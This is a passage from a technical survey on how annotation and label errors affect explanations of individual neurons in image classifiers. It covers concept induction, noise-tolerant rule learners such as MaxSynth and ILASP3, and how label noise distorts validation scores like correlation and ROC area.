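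The bias can reverse when negatives far outnumber positives. Suppose there are 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, and kettles appear in all the positives and 40 of the negatives. Coverage is 0.960 with perfect annotations. If the annotators miss half the kettles in each group, it rises to 0.975, because 20 negatives lose their kettle label and only 5 positives do. Averaging the accuracy on positives with the accuracy on negatives would remove this effect, but not the bias toward reliably recorded objects.

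The explanation chosen also depends on which concepts are available. Dalal and colleagues linked objects to the hierarchy but left out the scene labels, so ECII could choose "kitchen" only if someone had annotated a kitchen as an object. For neuron 6, ECII returned "dishcloth, toaster", and 16% of the matching photos activated the neuron. GPT-4 proposed "Kitchen", and 87% of the photos matching that label activated it.

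### Errors in the test on new images

Off-topic search results can push a good label below the 80% firing rate it needs for confirmation. For example, a neuron might fire on 95% of genuine photos and 20% of others. If a fifth of the search results are off-topic, the neuron fires on 80% of all the results, which is just enough to confirm the label. If a quarter are off-topic, the rate drops to 76% and the label is not confirmed.

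The search results hardly matter for a neuron that fires on almost everything. Neuron 43, labeled "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), fired on 96% of the photos for its label and 85% of the photos for other labels. The 80% rule uses only the first number, so the neuron would probably have passed even if every result had been off-topic.

An image search can also return photos for the wrong sense of a word. For neuron 62, ECII ranked "sideboard" first and "buffet" third, with coverage equal to three decimal places. Both words can mean the same piece of furniture, but the neuron was activated by 21% of the sideboard photos and 84% of the buffet photos. A search for "buffet" also returns photos of tables of food, and GPT-4 labeled this neuron "Dining Room". The neuron may well respond to dining scenes, in which case the "buffet" label passed because the search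 returned photos of the wrong kind of buffet.

The definition of "activated" is a bigger problem. Both versions of the work define it as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. They report that 91% of 47 held-out crosswalk photos reached that threshold, but they also give the photos' median activation as 4.13, which is impossible if 91% were above 8.72. In their paper on error margins, Dalal and colleagues list the same percentages for other neurons under "activation above zero", which is almost certainly what they counted.

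A confirmed label means at least 80% of the photos produced some activation, however weak. Under the stated rule, fewer than half of the held-out crosswalk photos would count, so "cross_walk" would fail. The threshold matters just as much for photos that don't belong to a neuron's label. Neuron 43 responds above zero to 85% of such photos, above 40% of its maximum to 20% of them, and above 60% to 3%.

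### How many labels survived

Dalal and colleagues ran the same test on labels from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect uses the image-text model CLIP to choose labels from 20,000 common English words, and needs no annotations. GPT-4 was given lists of the objects annotated in the positive images and in a sample of the negative images, and was asked to name what distinguished the positive ones. The last column of the table counts neurons that also responded significantly more strongly to photos for their own label than to those for other labels.

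| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct labels | Neurons that passed the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

The authors conclude that concept induction performed best. It did produce the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 found a confirmed label for more neurons. (One of GPT-4's two failures in the last column looks like a misprint: the authors give a z-score of −2.4 with a p-value of 0.164, where 0.016 would fit.)

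Concept induction's labels are often more specific than GPT-4's. For neuron 41, concept induction proposed "open_fireplace, coffee_table", and only 16% of other photos activated the neuron, against 42% for GPT-4's "Living Room". The two figures are not quite comparable, because each method's "other photos" were found with that method's remaining labels. GPT-4's labels included both "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior", so photos of bathroom interiors counted as non-bathrooms. Concept induction has the same flaw on a smaller scale, with "skyscraper" and "edifice, skyscraper".

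The pipeline also works on other data. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) applied it to a different network, InceptionV3, and a different scene dataset, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the significance test. Only 24 of the 32 labels are distinct, and six neurons share "snowy_mountain". Another label is "brocoli, cheese". The misspelling is presumably an annotator's, and exact name matching would treat the correctly spelled "broccoli" as a different concept.

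Their activation counts seem to have the same problem as the original ones. Supposedly, 53% of unrelated photos activated one "snowy_mountain" neuron, with a median activation of 0.23, compared with 5.99 for snowy mountains. A cut-off at 80% of the maximum could hardly be as low as 0.23.

### Replacing annotators with measurements

One way to avoid annotation errors is to compute the reference data directly from the images. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi did this in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026) for networks that classify crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. They studied what the networks pick up from small image patches that contain little or none of the plant in question. No object lists exist for 20-by-20-pixel patches, so they described each patch with 338 numbers computed from its pixels, such as edge strength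 or texture coarseness.

They divided each number's range into intervals, and each interval became a class in the knowledge base. DL-Learner then searched for combinations of intervals that separate high-activation patches from low-activation ones. The team used 70% of the patches for this search and the other 30% for testing. A concept passed if the test patches that fit it activated the neuron significantly more than the other test patches did, with at least a medium effect size.

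The study covered five datasets, five patch positions, four networks and three depths, which made 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of descriptors. Many dropped out before the test because DL-Learner found no concept, found only a trivial one, or left too few patches to compare. Of the 48,013 that were tested, 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all combinations. We can't use these rates to judge whether measurements work better than annotations, because Dalal and colleagues used a different test for the scene classifier.

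Measurements remove annotator error, because a formula gives the same patch the same value every time and does not omit objects for being small or boring. The test also does not depend on a search engine, since the program can check directly whether a held-out patch fits the concept.

However, the intervals introduce a new kind of threshold error, because two patches with nearly identical values can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The intervals also have equal widths between the lowest and the highest value, so one extreme patch can stop the descriptor from distinguishing between the others. If nearly all values lie between 0 and 1 but one patch has a value of 10, five equal intervals put all the ordinary patches in the first one. The team also used the held-out patches to set the boundaries, so the test data were not completely separate. The method still uses the 80% and 20% activation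 cut-offs, so their problems remain.

The resulting concepts also mean less to a reader. A person can look for a "crosswalk" in a photo, but few people could say whether a given patch has "a Gabor filter value between 0.105 and 0.150", which describes the strength of a particular striped texture. For one family of shape descriptors, Zernike moments, DL-Learner returned only the concept "Thing" in all 7,759 runs that produced a result.

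Choosing what to measure still requires human judgment or a substitute for it. The team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which descriptors to test at which depth. Edge and Gabor descriptors had the highest pass rates, 64.5% and 60.9%, but the team tested them only in the middle layers, where pass rates averaged 40.2%, compared with 12.0% in the deepest layers. The team acknowledges that the effect of the descriptor therefore cannot be separated from the effect of depth.

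### When the network learns from the labels

In concept induction, the labels don't affect the network. If an explanation is wrong, someone can fix the annotations and run the search again. This isn't possible with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "grey back" or "orange beak", and then use only those concepts to predict the class, such as the species of bird. Their builders train the concept units directly on concept labels, so errors in the labels change the units.

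Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from label errors on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and AwA2, a dataset of animals. They flipped each concept label with probability η (symmetric noise) and changed the class labels at the same rate. Corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much harm as corrupting both. The alignment score in the table measures how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts.

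| Dataset and noise rate | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| CUB, 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 71.8% |
| CUB, 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 58.4% |
| AwA2, 0% | 78.5% | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| AwA2, 20% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 75.0% |
| AwA2, 40% | 75.3% | 41.9% | 68.5% |

Concept accuracy is misleading here because it averages over concepts that noise affects very differently. At 40% noise on CUB, it is still 85.4%, even though the model has become almost useless for identifying birds. About 23% of the concepts lose more accuracy than average, and at this noise level the model gets them right only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts are all in this vulnerable group.

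Park and colleagues suggest that noise harms rare concepts by making all concepts look about equally common. The arithmetic supports this. With symmetric noise at rate η, a concept with prevalence π is labeled "present" in a share η + (1 − 2η)π of images. At 40% noise, a concept in 5% of images is labeled "present" in 41% of them, and over 90% of those labels are wrong. A concept in half the images is still labeled "present" in half, and 60% of those labels are right.

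Randomly flipping 40% of labels is a harsher test than most real datasets would provide, but even 10% noise lowered class accuracy on CUB by 16.6 percentage points. Real errors also tend to be systematic, and this experiment doesn't show how those would affect the results.

With these models, an expert can correct a wrong concept by hand to get a better prediction, but noisy training makes such corrections less effective too. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept for every test bird, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds. The model trained with 40% noise identified 53.1%, fewer than the clean model identified without any corrections. The errors had also distorted the step from concepts to species, where "grey back", an important clue for one kind of sparrow, had lost nearly all its weight.

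They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep performing well when its parameters change slightly. On CUB, it recovered 3.9 of the 24 points of class accuracy lost to 20% noise. It added more, 4.7 points, when the labels were clean, so on that dataset it looks more like a general improvement than a defense against noise. On AwA2, however, its benefit grew with the noise, from 1.3 points with clean labels to 4.7 points at 40% noise.

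## Rule learners that tolerate wrong examples

With ECII's default settings, a single wrong annotation can eliminate the right explanation. Other rule learners tolerate some mistakes. Most come from inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for logical rules that separate positive examples from negative ones. To explain a neuron, the program uses each image as an example, which is positive or negative depending on its activation label. It builds its rules from background knowledge, which consists of the recorded objects and the class hierarchy.

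### How one missing kettle excludes the right rule

In the strict version of the task, a rule must cover every positive example and no negative one. Suppose a neuron detects kettles. All four images that activate it show a kettle, but the annotator missed the kettle in image 4.

| Image | Neuron | Recorded objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | kettle, stove |
| 2 | active | kettle, window |
| 3 | active | kettle, table |
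| 4 | active | stove, curtain |
| 5 | inactive | stove, window |
| 6 | inactive | table, curtain |
| 7 | inactive | stove, table |
| 8 | inactive | window |

"Contains a kettle" is the right rule, but it is inadmissible because it doesn't cover image 4. A strict learner must use another rule, such as "contains a kettle, or contains both a stove and a curtain". That fits all eight images, but the second half is there only because of what image 4 happens to contain. A wrong activation label can also exclude the right rule. If image 2's activation falls just below the cut-off, the image becomes a negative example, and "contains a kettle" is inadmissible because it covers that image.

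No rule is admissible if two images have the same recorded objects but opposite activation labels, because no description of the objects can separate them. Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues (2022), in *EvoLearner*, note that one established learner, DL-FOIL, assumes that a perfect description exists and never stops searching if there is none. They add that a perfect description is often undesirable. A learner that can refer to individual examples could list all the positive ones, but the list would not help predict the label of a new image.

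### Accepting the best imperfect rule

The simplest remedy is to rank descriptions by the share of examples they classify correctly, as DL-Learner and ECII do. A user who accepts any description with at least 95% accuracy allows it to misclassify up to 5% of the examples.

ECII is fragile because it deletes every class that occurs in both the positive and negative examples, but users can turn this off. Sarker and Hitzler tried both settings on four groups of ADE20K problems. Keeping the shared classes raised accuracy in three of the four groups, from 74% to 100% in the smallest group, but ECII took roughly 4 to 14 times as long. Accuracy was measured on the same examples that ECII learned from, so the increases could also reflect overfitting.

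Ranking by accuracy alone encourages overfitting. ECII uses length only to break ties, so a longer description that classifies one more image correctly always ranks above a shorter one. Its default limits on the number of classes in a description restrain overfitting, but they are the same whether the labels are clean or noisy.

Wrong examples can also mislead the search for rules. Popper, an ILP system, generates a rule, tests it and uses any failure to narrow the search. If a rule misses a positive example, every more specific version will miss it too, so Popper discards them all. If a rule covers a negative example, Popper discards every more general version. This makes the search fast, but a single wrong example can rule out many good rules.

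*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) relaxed these constraints in a version called Noisy Popper, which compares rules with each other before discarding any. For example, suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and the best rule so far gets 180 of them right. If a new rule covers only 70 of the positives, more specific versions of it can get at most 170 right (those 70 plus all 100 negatives), so the program can safely discard them. If the new rule covered 95 positives, a more specific version might get 195 right, so the program would keep looking. In the experiments, Noisy Popper generally handled noisy data better than the original but ran more slowly.

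### Charging for errors and for length

A learner that accepts errors needs some way to decide when a longer rule is worth having. One answer is the minimum description length principle, which favors the hypothesis that gives the shortest account of the data. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built a learner on this principle, called MaxSynth. It first looks for small rules that fit some of the examples and then searches for the best combination of them. The best combination has the lowest

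cost = number of literals + false positives + false negatives

A literal is a rule's conclusion or one of its conditions. A false positive here is a negative example that the rule covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it does not cover.

In the kettle example, the correct rule, "the neuron fires if the image contains a kettle", now has the lowest penalty. It has two literals and one error, for a penalty of 3. The version with the stove and the curtain makes no errors but needs a second rule with three literals, which brings its penalty to 5. Having no rule at all has a penalty of 4, one for each active image.

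The same trade-off applies to larger problems. MaxSynth selects a 3-literal rule with 10 errors over an error-free 20-literal rule, because the first has a total of 13 literals and errors and the second has 20. Adding a literal lowers the total only if it removes more than one error. Random mistakes rarely share a feature that one or two literals could pick out, so leaving them as errors usually gives a lower total.

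This cost depends on the number of errors, not the error rate. With ten times as many images and the same error rate, the short rule would have a cost of 103. The long rule's cost would stay at 20 only if it made no errors on the new images. That would happen if its extra literals described a real pattern, but not if they only fit ten coincidences.

Like ECII's coverage score, this cost works badly when positives are rare. With 10 positive and 1,000 negative images, a 3-literal rule that covers all 10 positives and 1% of the negatives has a cost of 13. Having no rule has a cost of 10, so the learner returns no rule.

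One solution is to give examples different weights. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, describe ILASP3, which assigns each example a penalty and minimizes the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples they get wrong. If each of the 10 positives has a penalty of 100, having no rule costs 1,000 and the 3-literal rule still costs 13. A penalty can also be infinite, which forces the rules to fit that example. Someone explaining a neuron could use this for images that an expert has checked, and give lower penalties to images whose activation is close to the cut-off. (Wahlig lists ILASP among the systems that can't handle noise, but Law and colleagues had added these penalties three years earlier.)

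### Putting a prior on the amount of noise

MaxSynth treats one error as exactly as bad as one literal, which is a convenient choice rather than a derived one. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, measure both in bits. They imagine a sender who transmits a hypothesis *h* and then the examples *E*, using the hypothesis to shorten the second part. The total length is

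−log₂ P(*h*) − log₂ P(*E* | *h*)

In one worked example, the task is to learn a property of the numbers 0 to 9, given that 2 and 5 have it and 3 doesn't. The hypothesis "prime numbers have it" takes 12.1 bits, of which only 2 are for the rule itself and 10.1 encode how reliable it is and how many examples it covers. The examples take another 5.4 bits, for a total of 17.5.

The user supplies a prior on how often a rule's predictions will be right, which determines how many extra bits an error adds. If the prior puts the error rate at 13%, a label that contradicts the rule takes about 2.7 bits more to encode than one that agrees with it. At 0.02%, the difference is about 12.3 bits, and the learner will accept a much longer rule to avoid the error. The learner updates its estimate of the error rate as it processes examples, but the estimate changes slowly if the prior is strong.

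In the experiments, this method helped most with unbalanced data. Sharma and colleagues compared MaxSynth's cost with their message-length cost, which they approximated so that a solver could handle it. The message-length cost was 9.2 percentage points more accurate when all the examples were positive and 25.9 points more accurate when all were negative. With only positive examples, the lowest-cost rule under MaxSynth is "everything is positive". The message-length cost penalizes that rule because it allows so many examples that nobody observed. This could matter for neurons, which usually have far more negative examples than positive ones, although the negative-only result is less relevant because a neuron with no positive examples would hardly need an explanation.

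### How many examples random errors cost

If errors are random, a learner can overcome them with more data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey from November 2026, sets out the classic result, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. Suppose each label flips with probability η, whatever the input. A rule with a true error rate of *R* then disagrees with a share

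η + (1 − 2η)*R*

of the noisy labels. As long as η is below one half, a rule with a lower true error rate also has fewer expected disagreements. At η = 0.13, for instance, rules that are wrong on 2% and 10% of inputs disagree with 14.5% and 20.4% of the labels. The better rule still comes first, but the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 5.9.

The learner therefore needs enough examples to see the smaller gap. Let ε be the largest error rate we are willing to accept. The right rule and a rule with error ε differ by (1 − 2η)ε in their expected disagreements, so it is enough to measure every candidate's disagreement to within half of that. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) bounds the chance of missing this target for one candidate. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among all |*H*| candidates gives the Angluin–Laird bound:

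*m* ≥ 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

With this many examples, the candidate with the fewest disagreements has a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If we don't know η, we can use an upper bound on it.

The class hierarchy that Dalal and colleagues used for neurons has about 2 million classes. If each class is one candidate and δ is 5%, the bound gives these numbers of images:

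| Label error rate η | ε = 10% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,640 | 14,559 |
| 0.13 | 6,647 | 26,586 |
| 0.3 | 22,747 | 90,988 |

An error rate of 13%, which Oikarinen and colleagues measured for single raters, nearly doubles the number of examples required. An error rate of 30% makes it more than six times as high. The number of candidates matters much less because the requirement grows only with its logarithm. Allowing every pair of classes as well would raise the number of candidates to about 2 trillion, but at η = 0.13 and ε = 10% the number of examples required would rise only from 6,647 to about 11,700.

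Dalal and colleagues had 1,370 images, fewer than any number in the table. That may still have been enough, because the bound is loose. With perfect labels and a perfect rule among the candidates, the textbook bound for ε = 10% is only 176 images. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a tighter bound for noisy labels, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The guarantee has three limitations that matter for neurons:

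- It assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no such candidate. The ordering of the candidates still holds in that case, but the best one may be a poor explanation.
- The error rate is an average over all inputs. If a neuron fires on 1% of images, the rule "it never fires" has an error rate of 1% and easily passes at ε = 10%. To exclude it, ε has to be below 1%. At ε = 0.5% and η = 0.13, the bound is about 2.7 million images. Sampling equal numbers of active and inactive images avoids the problem.
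- The noise rate is hard to estimate without clean labels. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries upper bounds of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and stops when some candidate's disagreement rate is safely below the current one. This works because the right rule disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong. But if the best explanation of a neuron disagrees with 20% of the labels, the labels may be 20% wrong, or the right concept may be missing from the list.

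### What the noise experiments measured

Most experiments flip the labels of training examples at random and test the learned rules on clean ones. Law and colleagues did a version of this with two artificial tasks. ILASP3 had to learn what makes a graph Hamiltonian (some route visits every point exactly once and returns to the start) and, separately, someone's preferences between journeys. Accuracy stayed well over 90% on both tasks, even with 20% of the examples mislabeled. These are good results for complicated rules, but in artificial tasks an exact rule exists and the program has the vocabulary to express it.

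Hocquette and colleagues tested MaxSynth on drug design, game playing and program synthesis. They report that it can be more accurate than earlier learners and that it scales to "moderate amounts of noise".

Sharma and colleagues compared their message-length cost function with MaxSynth's on 30 datasets. For each task, they generated 10,000 random programs, selected the one with the lowest cost under each function, and measured its accuracy on test data. They added noise at five levels from 10% to 50% and found no significant difference between the two functions. They also found none on a naturally noisy dataset about Alzheimer's drugs.

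Two details limit what we can conclude. Sharma and colleagues added noise by choosing some of the examples and randomly relabeling each as positive or negative. If both outcomes were equally likely, about half the chosen examples kept their old label, so "50% noise" means about 25% wrong labels. The prior for noisy tasks was also far too optimistic, at about one error in 5,000 predictions (the 0.02% case above). Sharma and colleagues suspect that a better prior would have helped, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method works with a sensible noise setting.

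In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) used language models to turn short texts into facts, and MaxSynth then searched for rules using those facts. The language models also chose which properties and relations to record. One task was to decide which shoes suit a business occasion, and the other was based on Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of pieces. With 10% of the training labels flipped, accuracy was about 88% for shoes and 77% to 81% for Zendo, depending on the language model. Scores fell as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 20%.

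For comparison, Yang and colleagues also had language models write and refine the rules themselves, as code. Three of the four models scored 95% to 98% on shoes but only 47% to 60% on Zendo, and the fourth failed completely. A solver therefore seems to help mainly when the rule involves relations between objects. But each run tested only 20 examples, so differences of a few points mean little.

### GLIDR and errors in the background knowledge

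Flipping training labels does not test for many of the errors that affect explanations. In concept induction, the training labels record whether each input activates the neuron. A kettle missing from an image's annotations or a wrong subclass link is an error in the background knowledge, which most of these learners treat as certain. MaxSynth's cost function has no term for a wrong fact, and ILASP3's penalties apply only to examples.

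*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns rules about knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "Ann is the aunt of Ben". It starts with a weighted blend of all possible relations in each position of a rule and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, instead of testing one rule after another. Johnson and colleagues changed the relation in each training fact to a different one with probability *p*, in the background facts that the rules draw on as well as in the examples. They then measured how often GLIDR ranked the correct answer first when completing a fact.

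With clean data, it did so for 93% of the questions about family relationships, 88% of those about medical terms and 74% of those about kinship in an Aboriginal Australian community. On all three datasets, performance dropped only slightly until *p* reached 50%, and then declined steadily.

This result is better than a learner of yes/no labels could achieve, mostly because the task is different. Flipping half of a set of yes/no labels destroys all the information in them, but the family dataset has 12 relations. If half the facts get a wrong relation, and the wrong ones are spread evenly, the correct relation still appears 50% of the time and each of the other 11 only about 4.5%. Annotators' mistakes are rarely spread so evenly.

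Johnson and colleagues also corrupted only the training data, whereas someone who explains a neuron from flawed annotations usually has no clean set. The scores above are for the blended model. When the team extracted explicit rules, which a person would read as the explanation, the score for family relationships fell from 93% to 68% even with clean data.

### When errors follow a pattern

Random errors in the background knowledge can also mislead a learner if they affect some concepts more than others. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements has the same bias as ECII's coverage score. If annotators miss kettles more often than stoves, the learner can choose "stove" over "kettle" no matter how many images there are. The Angluin–Laird guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes the same noise for every candidate.

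Rule learners can sometimes tolerate errors that depend on the input. Diochnos discusses a model in which each label is exposed to corruption with the same probability, below one half, and an adversary decides which of the exposed labels to flip. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels still works, and needs no more examples than with random flips, provided the right rule is among the candidates. This method can fail when labels for some kind of input are wrong more often than right, as with the ImageNet kayaks that are all labeled "canoe".

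An adversary who can also replace the inputs is much more dangerous. Suppose the two candidate rules are "kettle" and "kettle or teapot", and 10% of images show a teapot but no kettle. If the adversary replaces one example in 11 with a wrongly labeled teapot, the training data contain as many teapots with the wrong label as with the right one. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so no learner can reliably reach an error rate below 10%.

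Choosing rules by description length makes patterned errors worse in one respect, because a short rule can capture the pattern. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 images that show a kettle and is inactive on 100 that don't. The annotators label a kettle on a stove "kettle", but tend to label one on a shelf "pot". Of the active images, 60 are labeled "kettle", 35 "pot" and 5 neither. Ten of the inactive images show real pots.

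- "Kettle" has 2 literals and misses 40 active images, for a cost of 42.
- "Kettle or pot" takes two rules with 4 literals in total. It misses 5 active images and covers 10 inactive ones, for a cost of 19.

MaxSynth would choose "kettle or pot". A reader would conclude that the neuron responds to two kinds of object, although the "or" comes from the annotators' habit of using two names for the same kind. With ten times as many images, the totals to minimize would be 402 for the correct rule and 154 for the wrong one, so the wrong rule would win by even more. If the annotators had instead skipped 40 kettles at random, adding "or pot" to the rule would not account for the missing labels.

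Wrong background knowledge produces the same kind of patch. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 images of machines, 30 of which show construction cranes, and the hierarchy lists cranes under "bird". The rule "machine" misses the cranes and has a penalty of 32, while "machine or crane" has a penalty of 4. The second rule is accurate, but it implies that cranes are not machines. An experienced reader might notice this and find the faulty link, so it is worth checking strange exceptions against the hierarchy before treating them as facts about the network.

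### Which learners have been tried on neurons

Of these learners, ECII and DL-Learner have been used to explain neuron activations. Dalal and colleagues applied ECII to scene classifiers and DL-Learner to plant classifiers. Both programs accept imperfect descriptions, but neither study added known errors to the annotations to see whether the chosen explanations changed.

The papers on Noisy Popper, MaxSynth, the message-length learner, ILASP3 and GLIDR report no tests on neuron activations. GLIDR comes closest, because Johnson and colleagues trained it together with an image network to recognize handwritten digits, but its rules were part of the system and didn't explain the units of an existing network. Dreossi (2025), in *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP*, plans to use ILASP and a related system, FastLAS, to explain networks' predictions about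 the weather and about images of bull sperm, but not to explain individual neurons.

MaxSynth could use the same kind of data as ECII, with activation labels as examples and lists of objects as facts. For language models, the pipeline of Yang and colleagues would be a natural starting point because it already turns text into facts that a solver can use. A fair test would run ECII and MaxSynth on the same neurons, first with carefully checked annotations and then with known errors added, including systematic ones. Until someone does this, support for using noise-tolerant learners on neurons comes only from theory and from results on other tasks.

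## How label errors change a validation score

An explanation selected by the search must still be tested on new inputs, whose labels also contain errors. Random errors can make a correct explanation look almost worthless when the concept is rare. A wrong explanation can look perfect if the labeler and the unit make the same errors.

A hypothetical set of 50,000 images contains 50 that show a lizard, the same proportion as for a single class in ImageNet's validation set. A neuron fires on those 50 images and no others, so "lizard" is a perfect explanation. A rater then mislabels each image with probability 13%, the rate that Oikarinen and colleagues first measured for single paid raters. On average, this rater labels 43.5 of the 50 lizard images "lizard", along with 6,493.5 of the 49,950 other images, so more than 99% of the images labeled "lizard" don't show one.

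### Errors that are independent of the unit

The calculation needs one assumption. Among images that contain the concept, the labeler must be equally likely to err whether or not the unit fires, and the same must hold among images that don't contain it. The two error rates, α and β, may differ. The share of images labeled as having the concept is then

π′ = (1 − β)π + α(1 − π) = α + (1 − α − β)π

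In the example, this is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.001 = 0.13074.

Covariance measures how much the activations and the labels rise and fall together. When the concept appears, a perfect label rises from 0 to 1, but the expected value of a label with errors rises only from α to 1 − β, a difference of 1 − α − β. The errors have no other connection to the activation, so they multiply the covariance by exactly 1 − α − β.

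To get the correlation, we divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the activations and the labels. The activations haven't changed, but the standard deviation of the labels goes from √[π(1 − π)] to √[π′(1 − π′)]. Therefore

noisy correlation = clean correlation × (1 − α − β) × √[π(1 − π) / (π′(1 − π′))]

For the lizard neuron, this is 0.74 × √(0.000999 / 0.113647), or 0.0694. The formula also works for graded activations.

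Recall, precision and IoU need a yes/no activation label. Let *s* be the share of images on which the unit is active and *R* its recall with correct labels. Then

- noisy recall *R*′ = α + (1 − α − β)*R*
- noisy precision = *sR*′ / π′
- noisy IoU = *sR*′ / (*s* + π′ − *sR*′)

| Score for the lizard neuron | Correct labels | 13% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.0067 |
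| IoU | 1 | 0.0066 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.069 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1 | 0.503 |

Recall holds up because it depends only on the 50 images that activate the neuron, so the 6,493.5 false positives elsewhere don't affect it.

### The area under the ROC curve

This area is the probability that a random image with the concept label activates the unit more than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit unrelated to the concept scores 0.5. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that

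noisy area = (1 − *A* − *B*) × clean area + (*A* + *B*)/2

Here *A* is the share of labeled images that lack the concept, and *B* is the share of unlabeled images that have it. The paper calls them α and β, which makes it easy to confuse them with the error rates. In the example, *A* is 99.3% and *B* is 0.015%, so the area is 0.503. Using 13% for both would give 0.87 instead.

Written in terms of the error rates, the formula becomes

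noisy area = ½ + (clean area − ½) × (1 − α − β) × π(1 − π) / (π′(1 − π′))

The last fraction also appears in the correlation formula, but under a square root, so the area's margin above chance shrinks more than the correlation does. The mean activation difference shrinks by the same factor as that margin. This difference is the average activation on labeled images minus the average on the rest.

The figure of 0.87 measures how well the label predicts whether the neuron fires, not the reverse. Oikarinen and colleagues list both directions among published evaluations, as "AUC" and "inverse AUC". A reported area under the curve means little here unless the paper gives the direction, because the same labels produce 0.87 in one direction and 0.503 in the other.

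### Why rare concepts suffer most

False positives cause nearly all of the drop in correlation in the example. The correlation would be 0.93 if the rater missed 13% of the lizards but marked no other images as lizards, and 0.08 if the rater found every lizard but also marked 13% of the other images. False positives outnumber true positives most easily when the concept is rare, as the next table shows for a perfect neuron when 13% of labels are wrong.

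| Images with the concept | Correlation | IoU | ROC area | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 500 (1%) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 25,000 (50%) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Much smaller error rates also lower the correlation. For the 50 lizards, an error rate of 1% reduces it to 0.30. Even at 0.1%, the correlation is only 0.71, because the rater marks about as many false lizards as real ones.

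The kind of error can matter more than the amount. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives a formula for how the best achievable ROC area changes when random labels replace some of the original ones. Replacing 26% of the labels with fair coin flips is equivalent to reversing 13% of them, and the formula again gives 0.503. But if the random labels are "lizard" only 0.1% of the time, the rate at which lizards actually occur, the area is 0.87 and the correlation is 0.74. A labeler with this error pattern misses about 26% of the lizards, twice as many as the rater in the main example, but wrongly marks only about 13 other images as lizards.

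Label errors still distort the score when the test images are chosen more carefully. Oikarinen and colleagues show raters more of the images that are likely to affect the correlation, then reweight the results to represent the whole dataset. They need far fewer images this way, but the reweighted estimate still approaches the correlation that the same raters would produce by labeling every image. For a single rater and the lizard neuron, that correlation is 0.069.

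### A concept twice as broad

Low scores would be tolerable if the right explanation still scored clearly higher than the others. Suppose 100 of the images show a reptile, including the 50 lizards, so "reptile" is too broad an explanation for the lizard neuron. The table adds two even broader concepts that also include every lizard.

| Explanation | Images | Clean correlation | Noisy correlation |
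|---|---|---|---|
| lizard | 50 | 1.00 | 0.0694 |
| reptile | 100 | 0.71 | 0.0691 |
| cold-blooded animal | 500 | 0.31 | 0.0673 |
| animal | 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.0284 |

"Lizard" and "reptile" have similar scores because their covariances are nearly equal. For a yes/no unit, the clean covariance is *s*(*R* − π). Both explanations have a recall of 1, so the covariance is 0.001 × 0.999 for "lizard" and 0.001 × 0.998 for "reptile". The 50 extra reptiles make almost no difference because the neuron does not fire on them.

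With clean labels, the penalty for breadth comes almost entirely from the standard deviation of the labels, which is 1.41 times as large for "reptile" as for "lizard". With noisy labels, the rater marks 6,537 images as lizards and 6,574 as reptiles. Nearly all of these marks are false, so the standard deviations differ by only 0.2% and the penalty for breadth nearly disappears.

The remaining gap of 0.0002 is far too small to detect, because random variation in which labels are wrong gives each correlation a standard deviation of about 0.0045. If the rater's errors on the two concepts are independent, "lizard" scores higher than "reptile" between 51% and 52% of the time. Reducing the gap's standard deviation to half the size of the gap would take about 140 million images with the same prevalence.

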